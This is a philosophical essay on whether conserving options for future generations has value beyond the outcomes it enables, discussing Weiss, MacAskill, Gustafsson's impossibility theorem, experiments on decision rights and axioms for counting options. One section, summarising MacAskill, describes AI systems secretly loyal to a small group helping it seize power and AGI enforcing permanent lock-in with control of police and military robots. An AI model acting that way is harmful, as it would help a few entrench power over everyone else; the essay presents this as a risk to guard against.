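# Does preserving options have value apart from the outcomes it enables?

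## What it means to conserve options for later generations

Theories of intergenerational justice concern what people now alive owe to those who will live after them. Most require each generation to leave its successors enough to live well on. Many also require it to leave them a range of choices, so that they can decide for themselves how to live. Environmental lawyers have applied this second requirement to species, water and cultural heritage. More recently, philosophers have applied it to advanced artificial intelligence, which might allow one generation to settle matters for every generation after it. It is unclear whether having more choices would still matter if later people would fare equally well with fewer.

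### Weiss's three principles

The best-known legal version comes from Edith Brown Weiss, a professor of international law at Georgetown University. In *The Planetary Trust*, Weiss (1984) compared the Earth to a trust, an arrangement in which a trustee looks after assets for someone else's benefit. In her account, each generation is both a beneficiary of what it received and a trustee for everyone still to come. She developed the theory in a 1989 book, *In Fairness to Future Generations*. In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, Weiss (2008) reprinted a short 1987 conference paper that summarizes the theory's three principles. Conservation of options requires each generation to maintain the diversity of the natural and cultural resource base. Conservation of quality requires it to leave the planet, on balance, no worse than it found it. Conservation of access requires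 it to give people fair use of what earlier generations left.

A generation can conserve the quality of what it passes on without conserving options. Weiss (1993), in *Intergenerational Fairness and Water Resources*, points out that a trust's investments can be sound but lack variety, or be varied but poor, and that either fault weakens the trust. Farmers have widely adopted crop strains that yield more but cope less well with a changing climate, while many wild varieties that could help agriculture adapt are disappearing. A generation that handed on rich fields all sown with one strain would have conserved quality but lost options. Weiss therefore recommends gene banks and the collection of germplasm, the seeds and other tissue from which people can regrow a plant. She also wants to conserve traditional peoples' knowledge of how to use plants, since seeds are of little use without it.

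Under Weiss's principle, a generation must not "unduly" restrict its successors' options. It owes them comparable diversity, though not necessarily the same items. Weiss allows that new technologies that create substitutes for a resource also help to satisfy the principle. The corresponding rights belong to generations as groups, regardless of how many people are in them or who they are, and she thinks that objective indices can show whether a generation has complied.

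Weiss adapts a device from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. She imagines a generation that does not know when in history it will live. Because it might come directly after a wasteful generation, it would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation does, and to be free to use it. No generation can count on this unless all of them accept the same duty, so each must pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it and with fair access to its resources.

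This reasoning leads fairly directly to conserving quality and access. The argument for conserving options needs a further premise, which Weiss supplies in her 2008 introduction: "we cannot predict the values of future generations". If a generation knew that its successors would want only wheat, it could leave them only wheat. Since no generation knows what its successors will want, it should leave them a varied stock that they can use to serve whatever values they turn out to have.

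That is already a reason about results. In the 1987 paper Weiss defines the principle by diversity alone, but in 1993 and again in 2008 she names what the options are for, which is to let later generations satisfy their own values. Her allowance for substitutes fits the same reading. If people use up a resource but invent something that does its job, they may have met their duty, whereas someone who prized each option for itself would still record a loss. (A defender of options could reply that the one worth having was always "feed the region in a dry year", and that this option survives.)

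Legal critics have mostly disputed other parts of the theory. Barresi (1997), in *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations*, shared Weiss's goals but thought her foundations fitted badly with Western legal traditions. Weiss, in *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"*, answered that the principle was already gaining acceptance. For example, legal experts reporting to the United Nations Commission on Sustainable Development in 1995 had named quality, options and access as its components.

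### Options and the kinds of value

Suppose a seed bank holds three strains of barley. The first gives the heaviest crop in ordinary years, the second survives drought and the third resists a fungus. An option is something a person, or a generation acting together, can do or bring about if it chooses, such as sowing the drought strain across the region next spring. The option set contains all the options open to a chooser in a situation, exactly one of which will be realised. Sowing half the land with one strain and half with another is therefore a separate option, and so is sowing nothing. Foreclosure means removing an option from later people. It happens if the bank's freezers fail, if a legislature outlaws a strain, or if the last people who can grow it die without teaching anyone.

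A thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to. The drought strain of barley has instrumental value if a drought comes and the strain feeds people. A thing has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. If the option to use the strain has intrinsic value, then later generations' *ability to choose* it is worth something even if they never sow it, never study it and take no comfort from having it in store. This is different from the view, held by some people, that the strain itself deserves to exist for its own sake as a living kind.

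The political philosopher Ian Carter uses the term "non-specific value" for the value of having options, regardless of which ones they are. Money has this kind of value because it is worth having before one knows what to buy. The curator of a seed bank has a similar reason to want many strains, since nobody knows which one will matter in a hundred years. Money's value is still instrumental, so a person can value having options, whichever they are, without valuing them for their own sake. Carter's argument that the value of freedom does not reduce to the value of the particular things one is free to do therefore does not by itself show that freedom is valuable for its own sake.

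### The same advice about advanced AI

In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, Weiss (2024) began to extend her theory to AI by calling for the trust to cover it explicitly, along with nuclear weapons, biotechnology and cyber technology. The philosopher William MacAskill makes the fullest case for keeping options open in the face of AI. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares the present to molten glass, which can still take many shapes. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, summarises MacAskill's argument that the living should avoid fixing values for later generations, who may disagree with them and will probably have more insight.

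In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, may set off an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems speed up AI research itself. This would produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. He makes four suggestions under the heading "Keeping our options open".

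One way to conserve options is to prevent autocracy. A small group could seize power with the help of AI systems secretly loyal to it, so MacAskill suggests requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to assist in coups, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. He would also delay the large-scale use of space. The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured that energy first could outgrow every rival without using force. Limits might take effect only once the space economy reached a certain size, such as 1% of the Earth's. He also wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless people renew them. Finally, he would slow the intelligence explosion, which would put off many irreversible decisions at once. The United States and China each have a motive to race ahead, but he thinks the leaders of both would dislike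 an economy that doubled every six months.

These suggestions can conflict. MacAskill notes that a single project strong enough to slow everyone else down might itself become the autocracy. In *How to Make the Future Better*, the Forethought essay that lists the suggestions, he also warns that he has not vetted them deeply and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

MacAskill has since described the condition he is aiming at in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). Viatopia is an intermediate state of society that is "on track for a near-best future ...". He compares humanity to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will keep options open. He distrusts blueprints for a perfect society because earlier ones now look dreadful. He also thinks it is not enough to fix the most urgent problem first, since superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once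 and people would need some way to rank them. He borrows Rawls's notion of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want, and looks for equivalents for whole societies, such as material abundance and the ability to avoid war. He lists "preserving optionality" as one of several conditions that help a society to steer, along with habits of reflection and forms of debate in which better arguments win.

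MacAskill thus defines viatopia by the future it leads to. A society with fewer options would be closer to viatopia than one with more if it were more likely to reach an excellent future. His conditions for viatopia even include enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures, which restricts what later people can do.

He is concerned about lock-in, a state of society that later people cannot, or predictably will not, leave. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their account, a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards.

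MacAskill argues that, until now, rulers have died, have failed to control what the next generation valued, and have had no institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes after death. AI could remove all of these limits. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it command of police and military robots, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital minds. Most new minds would be designed, and their makers could choose what those minds wanted. The usual causes of upheaval might also disappear, as inventions ran out or one power came to dominate the rest. Even a brief hold on power could be extended if a government used ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the forty after that. MacAskill estimates that the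 expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

A society can be locked in without losing options. MacAskill imagines a dictatorship whose citizens endorse it because someone designed them to, so the ruler doesn't need to watch or control them. Those citizens could change their government if they chose, since nobody would stop them, but they never will choose to. They may have no fewer options than people in a free country, and whatever is wrong with their situation is not a shortage of options.

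### The central objection

The main objection is that once we have counted all the outcomes, the options add no further value. Someone who makes this objection can still agree that options are worth a great deal and that destroying a seed bank would be a disaster.

Some invented figures show what this means. Let the ordinary barley yield 10 units in a normal year and 2 in a drought, and let the drought strain yield 6 in either. Droughts come one year in ten, and farmers know the weather before they sow. With the ordinary strain alone, the expected harvest is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. With both strains it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Keeping the drought strain is worth 0.4 units a year. In general, if *p(s)* is the probability of circumstance *s* and *v(x, s)* is the value of taking option *x* in it, then an option set *S* is worth

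Σ *p(s)* × max *v(x, s)*,

where the sum runs over all circumstances and the maximum over the options in *S*. A strain that no farmer would ever have reason to pick adds exactly zero. Anyone who awards the larger collection a bonus on top of this sum, says the objector, is either counting the same benefit twice or counting something that benefits nobody.

The outcome "in full" has to include the harvests, the security people feel because the bank is well stocked, the skill they gain by deciding and any resentment at finding the shelves empty. It cannot include the mere fact that other strains were available, because the objector would then be conceding that availability matters in itself. A fair test therefore compares two histories that match in everything people do, feel and learn, and differ only in whether the bank held some unused strains. The objector holds that neither history is better,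 while a defender of the intrinsic value of options has to hold that the one with the fuller bank is better, if only slightly.

Weiss and MacAskill could accept the objection and keep most of their recommendations. MacAskill says that his subject is how to bring about good outcomes, though he grants that other moral considerations count. He leaves aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. Both would, however, have to stop treating the principle as a separate reason. If closing an option would predictably lead to better results, preserving options would not in itself be a reason to keep it open.

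Adding an option can never lower the sum above if choosers pick well and nobody else reacts to what is open to them, since they can ignore what they do not want. Critics deny both assumptions, arguing that a larger menu can leave people worse off and that bargainers sometimes gain by giving up options. Others doubt that anyone can tell whether two generations have "comparable" options when each may have infinitely many. Some technologies seem to be options that later generations would be better off without. People who grow up without something may never miss it, which makes it hard to say whom its loss has harmed.

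## The insurance example and whether choice has value of its own

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, offered a case in which an unused option seems to make someone better off. Two people are starving. One has nothing to eat, and the other has food but refuses it for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second person is better off overall because she could have eaten. The philosopher Gustafsson (2020) retells the case in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* before arguing against Sen's conclusion.

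An objector can reply that the two outcomes differ, since one person is fasting and the other is only starving. Sen anticipated this reply. Gustafsson points out that it still refers to unchosen options, because a person counts as fasting only if she could have eaten. The objector has just moved that fact into the description of what she did.

The two people also differ in that the one who fasts has a purpose and knows she can stop. To remove these differences, suppose that two women fast for the same religious reason, each in a house with a closed larder that she believes is full. Thieves have emptied one of the larders, but neither woman opens the door. Only one of them could have eaten, but it is much less obvious that she is better off. Sen's original example may therefore be convincing mostly because acting for one's own reasons has value, and both of these women do that.

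### Five conditions and a contradiction

Gustafsson asks what conditions the intrinsic value of choice would have to meet if it existed, and tries to prove that nothing could meet them. His argument does not rely on intuitions about single cases.

His example has three options: buying insurance, skipping it, and getting it free. Rational people can differ over whether to buy or skip, since a policy costs money now and reduces risk later, but no rational person would prefer either of these to getting it free. An option set with only one member means the person has no choice. If the set is {buy}, for example, she has to pay for insurance whether or not she wants it.

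Gustafsson then compares option sets by how good the freedom of choice in them is for its own sake, leaving aside how good the results are. He argues that if this kind of value exists, five conditions hold:

1. Rational diversity: if a rational person could prefer either of two options, a choice between them offers better freedom than facing just one of them.
2. Dominated options: new options do not improve freedom if every rational person must rank all of them below some option that was already there.
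3. Expansion: new options never make freedom worse, provided that the old ones remain.
4. Parity: no one-option set offers better freedom than any other one-option set.
5. Transitivity: if one set offers at least as good freedom as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first offers at least as good freedom as the third.

The first condition expresses the liberal idea that people should be able to decide for themselves whether to insure, even if they would have bought a policy anyway. Gustafsson supports the second with another of Sen's examples, in which a dealer who already offers one car adds a similar one with a defective gearbox, leaving the customer's opportunities no better than before. The defence of parity is that neither situation contains any choice. It is plainly better to end up with free insurance than to have to pay, but that difference lies in the results.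 Transitivity holds for comparisons in general, such as "at least as tall as".

The proof also assumes that option sets like those in the insurance example exist, which is hard to doubt. The economist Robert Sugden gives the example of a dental operation that comes in three versions. One is painful, one has side effects, and one has neither. Patients can reasonably disagree about whether pain is worse than side effects, but all of them should prefer the version with neither.

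The contradiction then takes seven steps:

1. {buy, skip, free} offers at least as good freedom as {free}, by Expansion.
2. {buy, skip, free} does not offer better freedom than {free}, by Dominated options, since everyone should prefer free insurance to both of the additions.
3. So {free} and {buy, skip, free} offer equally good freedom.
4. {buy, skip, free} offers at least as good freedom as {buy, skip}, by Expansion.
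5. {buy, skip} offers better freedom than {buy}, by Rational diversity.
6. So {free} offers better freedom than {buy}, by Transitivity.
7. {free} does not offer better freedom than {buy}, by Parity.

The sixth and seventh lines cannot both be true. The sixth follows because {free} is as good as the full set, the full set is at least as good as {buy, skip}, and {buy, skip} is better than {buy}. If {buy} were at least as good as {free}, it would also be at least as good as {buy, skip}, which contradicts the fifth line.

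Logic alone does not settle which condition to give up. Gustafsson gives up Rational diversity because it is the only one that requires any two option sets to differ in the intrinsic value of their freedom. The other four conditions are all true if no option set has such value, so giving up Rational diversity in this way means giving up the intrinsic value of freedom of choice. Anyone who rejects another condition instead has to explain how freedom of choice could be good in itself even though its value would violate a condition that seems plausible.

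Sugden questioned this method, asking how anyone can have reliable intuitions about what the intrinsic value of choice would be like if choice has no such value. Gustafsson answers that atheists reason in the same way when they argue from the existence of evil that God does not exist. They consider what a wholly good and all-powerful being would do, and their disbelief in such a being does not make that reasoning worse.

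Another worry is that the method proves too much, because a parallel argument could show that democracy has no intrinsic value. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no voting rule can meet a short list of attractive conditions. Gustafsson is willing to accept that democracy is valuable mainly for its results. He also doubts that Arrow's conditions are as compelling as his own, since Arrow himself rejected one of them.

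### Hurka on having something to refuse

The philosopher Thomas Hurka would reject the second line of the proof. He understands agency as making a causal impact on the world and settling facts about it, and he thinks it is an ideal that people realise more fully when they have more options. This holds even if the extra options are bad, because to have ten options rather than only the best of them, he writes, "is to be able to say no nine times", and the person is responsible for each refusal.

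Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss offers to cut her salary to any lower amount she chooses. The boss doesn't pressure her to accept, and she keeps her present pay. She has many new options, and each gives her something to refuse, but it is hard to believe that her situation has improved at all. Hurka allows that additional options may not count if they are trivial, meaning that they do not affect goals around which someone organises days or years of her life. But a large pay cut would affect such goals, so that exception does not help him here.

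A second argument reaches the same conclusion in two stages. The first stage starts with free insurance alone and adds two other free policies that differ from it only in ways nobody could have reason to care about, such as the reference number. Adding these near-copies should not improve anyone's freedom. The second stage turns one copy into a policy that costs money and the other into no policy at all. Making options worse should not improve anyone's freedom either. The result is the original set of three, which therefore offers no better freedom than free insurance alone. Hurka could object that the second stage makes the set more varied, but Gustafsson answers that the attractive features, safety and no cost, were both there already.

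Hurka and Gustafsson disagree about whether it is an achievement to refuse something that no sensible person would accept. Hurka's view seems more plausible when the bad option is tempting. A former smoker who keeps cigarettes in a drawer may deserve credit for refusing them every evening, but few of her friends would put them there for her sake. Hurka accepts that some gains in autonomy are not worth seeking. If later generations have reason to want the ability to ruin their soil, it would have to be that refusing to use that ability is an achievement, which is a rather doubtful reason.

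### Jones and Sugden on two kinds of valuable choice

Gustafsson's theorem is a variation on an earlier one by Sugden and the political theorist Peter Jones. In their 1982 example, a prisoner learns that the guards will no longer lock his cell at night but will shoot him if he leaves it. Jones and Sugden assumed that gaining an option makes a person's freedom more valuable if and only if he could reasonably prefer that option to everything he had before. They also assumed that all sets containing a single option offer equally valuable freedom.

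Suppose the prisoner's only option is to be shot. Adding the option to stay in his cell would be significant, so {stay, be shot} offers better freedom than {be shot}. Now suppose his only option is to stay. Adding the option to be shot contributes nothing, so {stay, be shot} is no better than {stay}. Therefore {stay} offers better freedom than {be shot}, although neither offers any choice.

Gustafsson thinks defenders of intrinsic value can answer this version by saying that the option of staying alive improves the prisoner's prospects but not his freedom, since a choice made under threat of death is a poor example of a valuable choice. But his own theorem rules out this reply, because rational diversity applies only when a rational person could prefer either option, and no rational person would prefer to be shot.

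Jones and Sugden thought that the phrase "intrinsic value of choice" covers two different things. An option set may be valuable because it can satisfy many reasonable preferences, or because it requires people to make significant choices. Each condition in the proof sounds right under one of these readings, and people overlook the conflict between the conditions because they switch readings as they go. Jones and Sugden did not conclude that choice lacks intrinsic value.

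In the insurance example, free insurance suits both cautious and bold people. If we value a set of options by the range of preferences it can satisfy, {free} is better than {buy}, so Parity is false. If we value it by the significant choices it offers, Expansion is false, because adding free insurance to a choice between buying and skipping turns a decision that required weighing money against safety into one that needs no thought. Sugden accepts this for a similar case, and adds that people may not enjoy the harder decision that develops their faculties. Gustafsson answers that if hard decisions are good because they develop faculties, their value is instrumental.

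He has a further reply to anyone who rejects Expansion on the ground that only reasonable choices count. Suppose that free insurance is only very slightly better than whichever of the other two options a person likes best, while people differ strongly over buying and skipping. Adding the free policy would then destroy a momentous choice and give a tiny benefit in return. If the lost choice had substantial value of its own, the addition should make things worse overall. Yet it would be strange for a liberal to regret that people had gained another good option and kept all their old ones. (A very long menu might confuse them, but this one has three items.)

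As for the two meanings, Gustafsson says that his conditions apply to the overall value of freedom of choice, with every separate kind added in. A defender might reply, with some justice, that this isn't decisive, because if one kind breaks Parity, a total that includes it may well break Parity too. Gustafsson then has to argue that a single imposed outcome's ability to please everyone is not part of *freedom of choice*, even if it is welcome.

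### Whether all one-option sets are equal

Another of Sen's examples challenges this point. Suppose you decide to spend Sunday reading Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*, though you could have read any book you own. On a second Sunday, somebody orders you to read *Cymbeline*. On a third, somebody orders you to read the memoirs of a matinee idol, which you would never have picked. Sen thinks that you are less free on the second and third Sundays than on the first, but that it would be absurd to call you equally unfree on those two.

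If that is right, Parity is false and the proof fails at its last line. Gustafsson replies that neither order leaves you any choice, so the two situations do not differ in freedom of choice and therefore cannot differ in the intrinsic value of that freedom. He suggests that Sen means something wider, the freedom to lead the life one would choose to lead. Gustafsson once held a view closer to Sen's, that a set of options offers more freedom if it would serve a wider range of possible preferences, but he later abandoned it.

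This dispute is partly about what "freedom" means. The wider freedom may well matter more to people than freedom of choice. But a generation could give its successors that wider freedom by correctly guessing what they would want and leaving them only that. Anyone who escapes the theorem by appealing to the wider freedom therefore has a reason to satisfy successors' wishes, but no longer has a reason to leave them several options.

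Matthew Kramer, a legal and political philosopher, denies that one-option sets exist. He argues that if you are free to do something, you are also free not to do it, and that even a person in the path of an unstoppable moving wall can either walk or stay passive. Gustafsson avoids this objection by defining an option as something that a person can choose or that will happen to her regardless, so a set can have one member without containing any free action. This definition seems fair, since everyone needs a way to describe a situation in which nothing a person does will change the result.

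### Carter on wants that nobody can predict

Carter argues that options have non-specific value because people do not know what they will want in thirty years, and know even less about what their great-grandchildren will want.

In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work, Carter (2021) explains why this matters for the objection that options add nothing of their own. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka had argued that talk of how much freedom someone has is redundant, because we can say everything important by discussing particular freedoms and what each is good for. Carter agrees that this would follow if we measured freedom by giving more weight to better options, which he thinks is the only kind of measure Dworkin and Kymlicka considered. He holds that the amount of freedom also matters, and that we must measure it without asking how good each option is.

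The theorem does not touch the argument from ignorance, because instrumental value does not have to satisfy Parity. Some invented figures show this. Suppose you don't know whether you will turn out cautious or bold, and think each equally likely. If you are cautious, buying insurance will be worth 7 to you and skipping it 5. If you are bold, buying will be worth 5 and skipping 7. Free insurance will be worth 8 either way. The method used for the barley strains gives these values:

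| Option set | If cautious | If bold | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {buy} | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| {buy, skip} | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| {free} | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| {buy, skip, free} | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Being able to choose between buying insurance and skipping it is worth 1 more than having to buy it, because you cannot yet tell what you will want. Adding two inferior options to free insurance is worth nothing. {free} has a higher value than {buy}, even though each contains only one option. This would be a contradiction if the values measured freedom for its own sake, but it is expected because they measure likely results.

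Carter's argument thus gives a secure reason to keep options open, of the same kind as Weiss's. But it doesn't show that options have more than instrumental value, because the reason exists only while people don't know what they will need. If a generation never needs a stored strain of barley, the argument implies only that storing it was sensible beforehand, not that having it made their lives better. In the same way, it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down.

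But Carter claims more than this in the interview, where he holds that freedom is valuable as such, as well as for what it brings about and as a part of other goods. If "as such" means for its own sake, he has to respond to the theorem after all. By his measure, someone who can buy, skip or get free insurance has more freedom than someone who can only get it free, so he would have to join Hurka in rejecting the condition on dominated options. The example of the employee with the useless pay cuts would then be as much a problem for him as it is for Hurka.

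### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure the intrinsic value of choice by seeing how much money people give up to keep it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports an experiment in Zurich, mostly with students, in which a "principal" and an "agent" shared a project. Whoever held the right to decide chose between two versions of the project and set a level of effort from 0 to 100, which was also the percentage chance of success. In most rounds, one version paid the principal more and the other paid the agent more. Effort cost money, and only the person deciding paid for it.

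The principal held the right to decide at the start. Without knowing how much effort the agent had chosen, she named the lowest effort at which she would let him decide. If he had chosen at least that much, the right passed to him. Her answer showed the level of effort at which she was indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up.

In one of the ten games, a principal who cared only about her average winnings would choose an effort of 60 for herself and hand control to any agent who chose 40 or more, because she would expect 136 points from either her own effort of 60 or an agent's effort of 40. If she instead required an effort of 60 from the agent, she would be treating a gamble worth 154 points on average as no better than her own gamble worth 136. The 18-point difference would be the value she placed on control.

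Real principals may also dislike risk or care about what the agent earns, so average winnings are not a reliable guide. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues therefore turned each principal's decisions into pairs of lotteries. One lottery in each pair matched the results of keeping control, and the other matched the results of giving it up at her own threshold. They showed her the lotteries in random order, without saying where they came from, and asked what certain sum she would accept in place of each. If she placed no value on control itself, she should have valued the two lotteries in a pair equally.

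On average, the 69 principals valued the lotteries from giving up control 16.7% more highly than those from keeping it, which means they had insisted on a better gamble before they would give up the right to decide. About 83% of them put a positive value on control and 16% a negative one. The average value of control was positive in all ten games, and it roughly doubled when the researchers doubled the payoffs and costs, so people were not just paying a small fixed sum to be in charge.

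In an online experiment with real payoffs, Feldhaus and co-authors separated the value of choosing from the value of what people got by choosing. They estimated the average intrinsic value of choice at 8.9% of participants' endowments, the money they started with. This figure is not directly comparable to the 16.7%, which is a difference between the values of two lotteries. Feldhaus and co-authors conclude that policies that restrict choice can leave people worse off even when their material outcomes stay the same.

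"Intrinsic" has a broader meaning in these experiments than in philosophy. It covers whatever remains after the researchers account for payoffs and for attitudes to risk and to other people's earnings. This can include pride, the enjoyment of getting one's way and the discomfort of depending on a stranger. Bartling and colleagues note that their design cannot separate the appeal of holding the right from the dislike of being subordinate. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that compared power, independence from others and self-reliance as possible motives. Only self-reliance had a significant effect.

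Someone who denies that options have intrinsic value can accept all of this, since the satisfaction of relying on oneself is part of the full outcome. But the experiments count against judging a policy by money alone. If later generations resemble these participants, leaving decisions to them will benefit them in a way that a tally of their material goods would not include.

Even if people paid for options that gave them no satisfaction, this would show only that they valued those options. Gamblers pay extra for lucky numbers, but that does not make the numbers lucky. If paying to keep a decision right proved that choice is good in itself, the 16% who preferred to be rid of theirs would prove that choice is bad in itself. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice of Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) found a preference for making one's own choices in general population samples from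 nine countries, but its strength differed starkly between them. If choice has value for its own sake, that value presumably does not vary by country.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) suggested in *Econometrica* that their method could help ground concepts such as freedom of choice in what people's decisions reveal. Other economists doubt that decisions about menus reveal even how well off people are. In a laboratory experiment on redistribution and in surveys about important economic decisions, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky found that such methods mismeasure welfare because people's preferences depend on the set of options they are choosing from.

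The satisfaction of choosing may also depend on having something good to choose. In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020) gave some participants a choice and others none in a simulated sales task and a card task. Participants who could choose were more satisfied with their gains, but having a choice made no difference to satisfaction when participants lost money.

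## Counting options when there are infinitely many

Weiss wants each generation to leave the next a comparable range of options, and Carter thinks the amount of freedom matters as well as its quality. Both need a way to tell whether one range of options is larger than another, and the obvious method is to count the options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to use this method.

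### How three axioms lead to counting

The axioms concern how much freedom of choice a set of options offers, where all the options come from some finite list:

- No choice: all one-option sets offer equal freedom. (This is Gustafsson's Parity.)
- Two beat one: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or taking it away again, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

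We can call the three strains of barley from earlier O (ordinary), D (drought) and F (fungus-resistant). No choice makes {O} and {D} equal, so adding F to both makes {O, F} and {D, F} equal, by Independence. Likewise, {D} and {F} are equal, so adding O to both makes {O, D} and {O, F} equal. Pattanaik and Xu also assume transitivity, so all three pairs are equal.

{O, D} offers more than {O} by Two beat one. Since all single options are equal, any pair offers more than any single option. By Independence, adding F to both {O, D} and {O} preserves their order, so {O, D, F} offers more than {O, F}, and therefore more than any pair.

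We can also compare pairs with nothing in common, such as {O, D} and two strains of wheat, {V, W}, by swapping one option at a time. {O, D} offers as much freedom as {V, D}, which offers as much as {V, W}. Repeating these steps settles every comparison between finite sets, and one set offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more members, whatever they are.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this a "naive principle". Their theorem is useful mainly because anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which axiom is false.

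Sen rejected the No choice axiom for the reason he gave in his *Cymbeline* example. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, agrees with Gustafsson that the axiom holds, and thinks any theory of freedom that denies it has failed.

The proof depends heavily on the No choice axiom. Without it, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) showed in *Freedom of choice*, we can give each option any positive weight and rank sets by their total weight, and the ranking will still satisfy Two beat one and Independence. Adding No choice forces all the weights to be equal, so ranking by total weight becomes the same as counting options.

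### Near-duplicates and descriptions

One person can walk to work by ten routes, while another can walk by one route or cycle by one route. The first person has five times as many options as the second. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) uses this case to show that more options can come with less variety.

The independence axiom causes the trouble here. Suppose one traveller can only take a train and another can only drive a blue car. Neither has a choice, so they count as equally free. If each can then also drive a red car, independence requires that they remain equally free, although the first has gained a new way to travel and the second has gained only a new colour of car. Klemisch-Ahlert quotes Pattanaik and Xu themselves as saying that the axiom's major failure is that it ignores how close or similar the alternatives are.

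Bringing similarity back into the ranking is surprisingly hard. Under one natural rule, the better of two possible additions to a set is the one that differs more from the option it most resembles in the set. As Cote reports, the philosopher Martin van Hees proved that no transitive ranking can follow this rule if there are at least four options. Other rules for diversity exist, but each assumes a particular view of what diversity is.

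The number of options also depends on how we describe them. Suppose one guest may take a bottle of red wine or a bottle of white, and another may choose a bottle from either of two well-stocked cellars. If we count bottles for the first guest and cellars for the second, each has two options. We could count bottles for both, but even when we count consistently, the result can depend on what we count. Someone who can walk or cycle has more options than someone who can catch any of ten buses if we count means of transport, but fewer if we count vehicles. Similarly, one seed bank curator might count species, another strains and a third individual genes, and they could disagree about which of two collections was larger even though each counted consistently.

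### A hand raised to any height

So far the lists have been finite. Suppose Ann can raise her hand to any height from 0 to 1 metre, and Ben can raise his to any height from 0 to 2 metres. Both have infinitely many options. Mathematicians call two infinite collections equal in number if their members can be paired off with none left over. Ann and Ben have equally many options in this sense, because each of Ann's heights can be paired with twice that height for Ben, so that 0.3 metres goes with 0.6 and 1 goes with 2. Every height on either side then has exactly one partner.

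By count, then, Ann has as many options as Ben. If a law forbids Ben to raise his hand above 1 metre, he loses half his range but still has as many options as before. The number would be the same even if the law confined him to the first millimetre.

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to measure a person's freedom as a whole. Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher, proposed the fraction

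*F* / (*F* + *U*),

where *F* is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from doing and *U* is the number that somebody does prevent. If both numbers are infinite, the fraction has no definite value.

A duty to later generations adds a difficulty, because their options include inventions that nobody can yet list. Nobody in 1900, for example, could have listed moving a single gene from one strain of barley to another. Even with a perfect method of counting, a count made now would leave out the options that depend on later discoveries, and those may well matter most.

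### Comparing only sets that contain one another

The most cautious repair is to call one set larger than another only when it contains everything in the other and something more. Ben's heights include all of Ann's and more, so he has the larger range, and the law takes something from him. For finite sets, Klemisch-Ahlert proved that all rankings by positive weights place one set above another exactly under this condition, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree on these cases. If neither set contains the other, some weights rank the first higher and others rank the second higher.

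This repair also works when future inventions are unknown. Suppose a seed bank loses a strain and nothing else changes. Anything our successors could invent without the strain, they could also have invented with it, by leaving it in the freezer. We can therefore know that the loss made the set of options smaller without listing the inventions.

But something else nearly always does change. A dam removes the options that a free-flowing river gives people and adds the ones that come with electricity, so neither set contains the other. Weiss allows a generation to use up a resource if it invents a substitute, but we cannot use containment to judge whether the exchange was fair. Containment also does not measure size, so it cannot settle whether Ben would be worse off losing every height above 1 metre or losing only the height of 0.37 metres.

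### Measuring length and volume

If we measure the two ranges instead of counting their members, Ann has 1 metre and Ben has 2, as common sense suggests. The same idea works in more dimensions. *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice* (Xu, 2004) applies it to everything a person can afford to buy. Suppose she has 10 coins, apples cost 1 coin and loaves cost 2, and she can buy fractions of either. Her options form a right triangle with perpendicular sides of 10 apples and 5 loaves, and its area is ½ × 10 × 5 = 25. If the price of apples doubles, the area falls to 12.5, so by this measure she has lost half her freedom of choice.

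Xu derived the measure from three axioms, which require, roughly, that we treat the goods alike, that larger sets offer more freedom, and that the ranking does not depend on the units in which we measure each good. But if the shop stops selling bread, the triangle shrinks to a line, which has zero area, so by this measure she has no more freedom than someone with no money. Similarly, a finite set of separate points, such as the strains in a seed bank, has zero length, so destroying two strains out of three would not change the measure.

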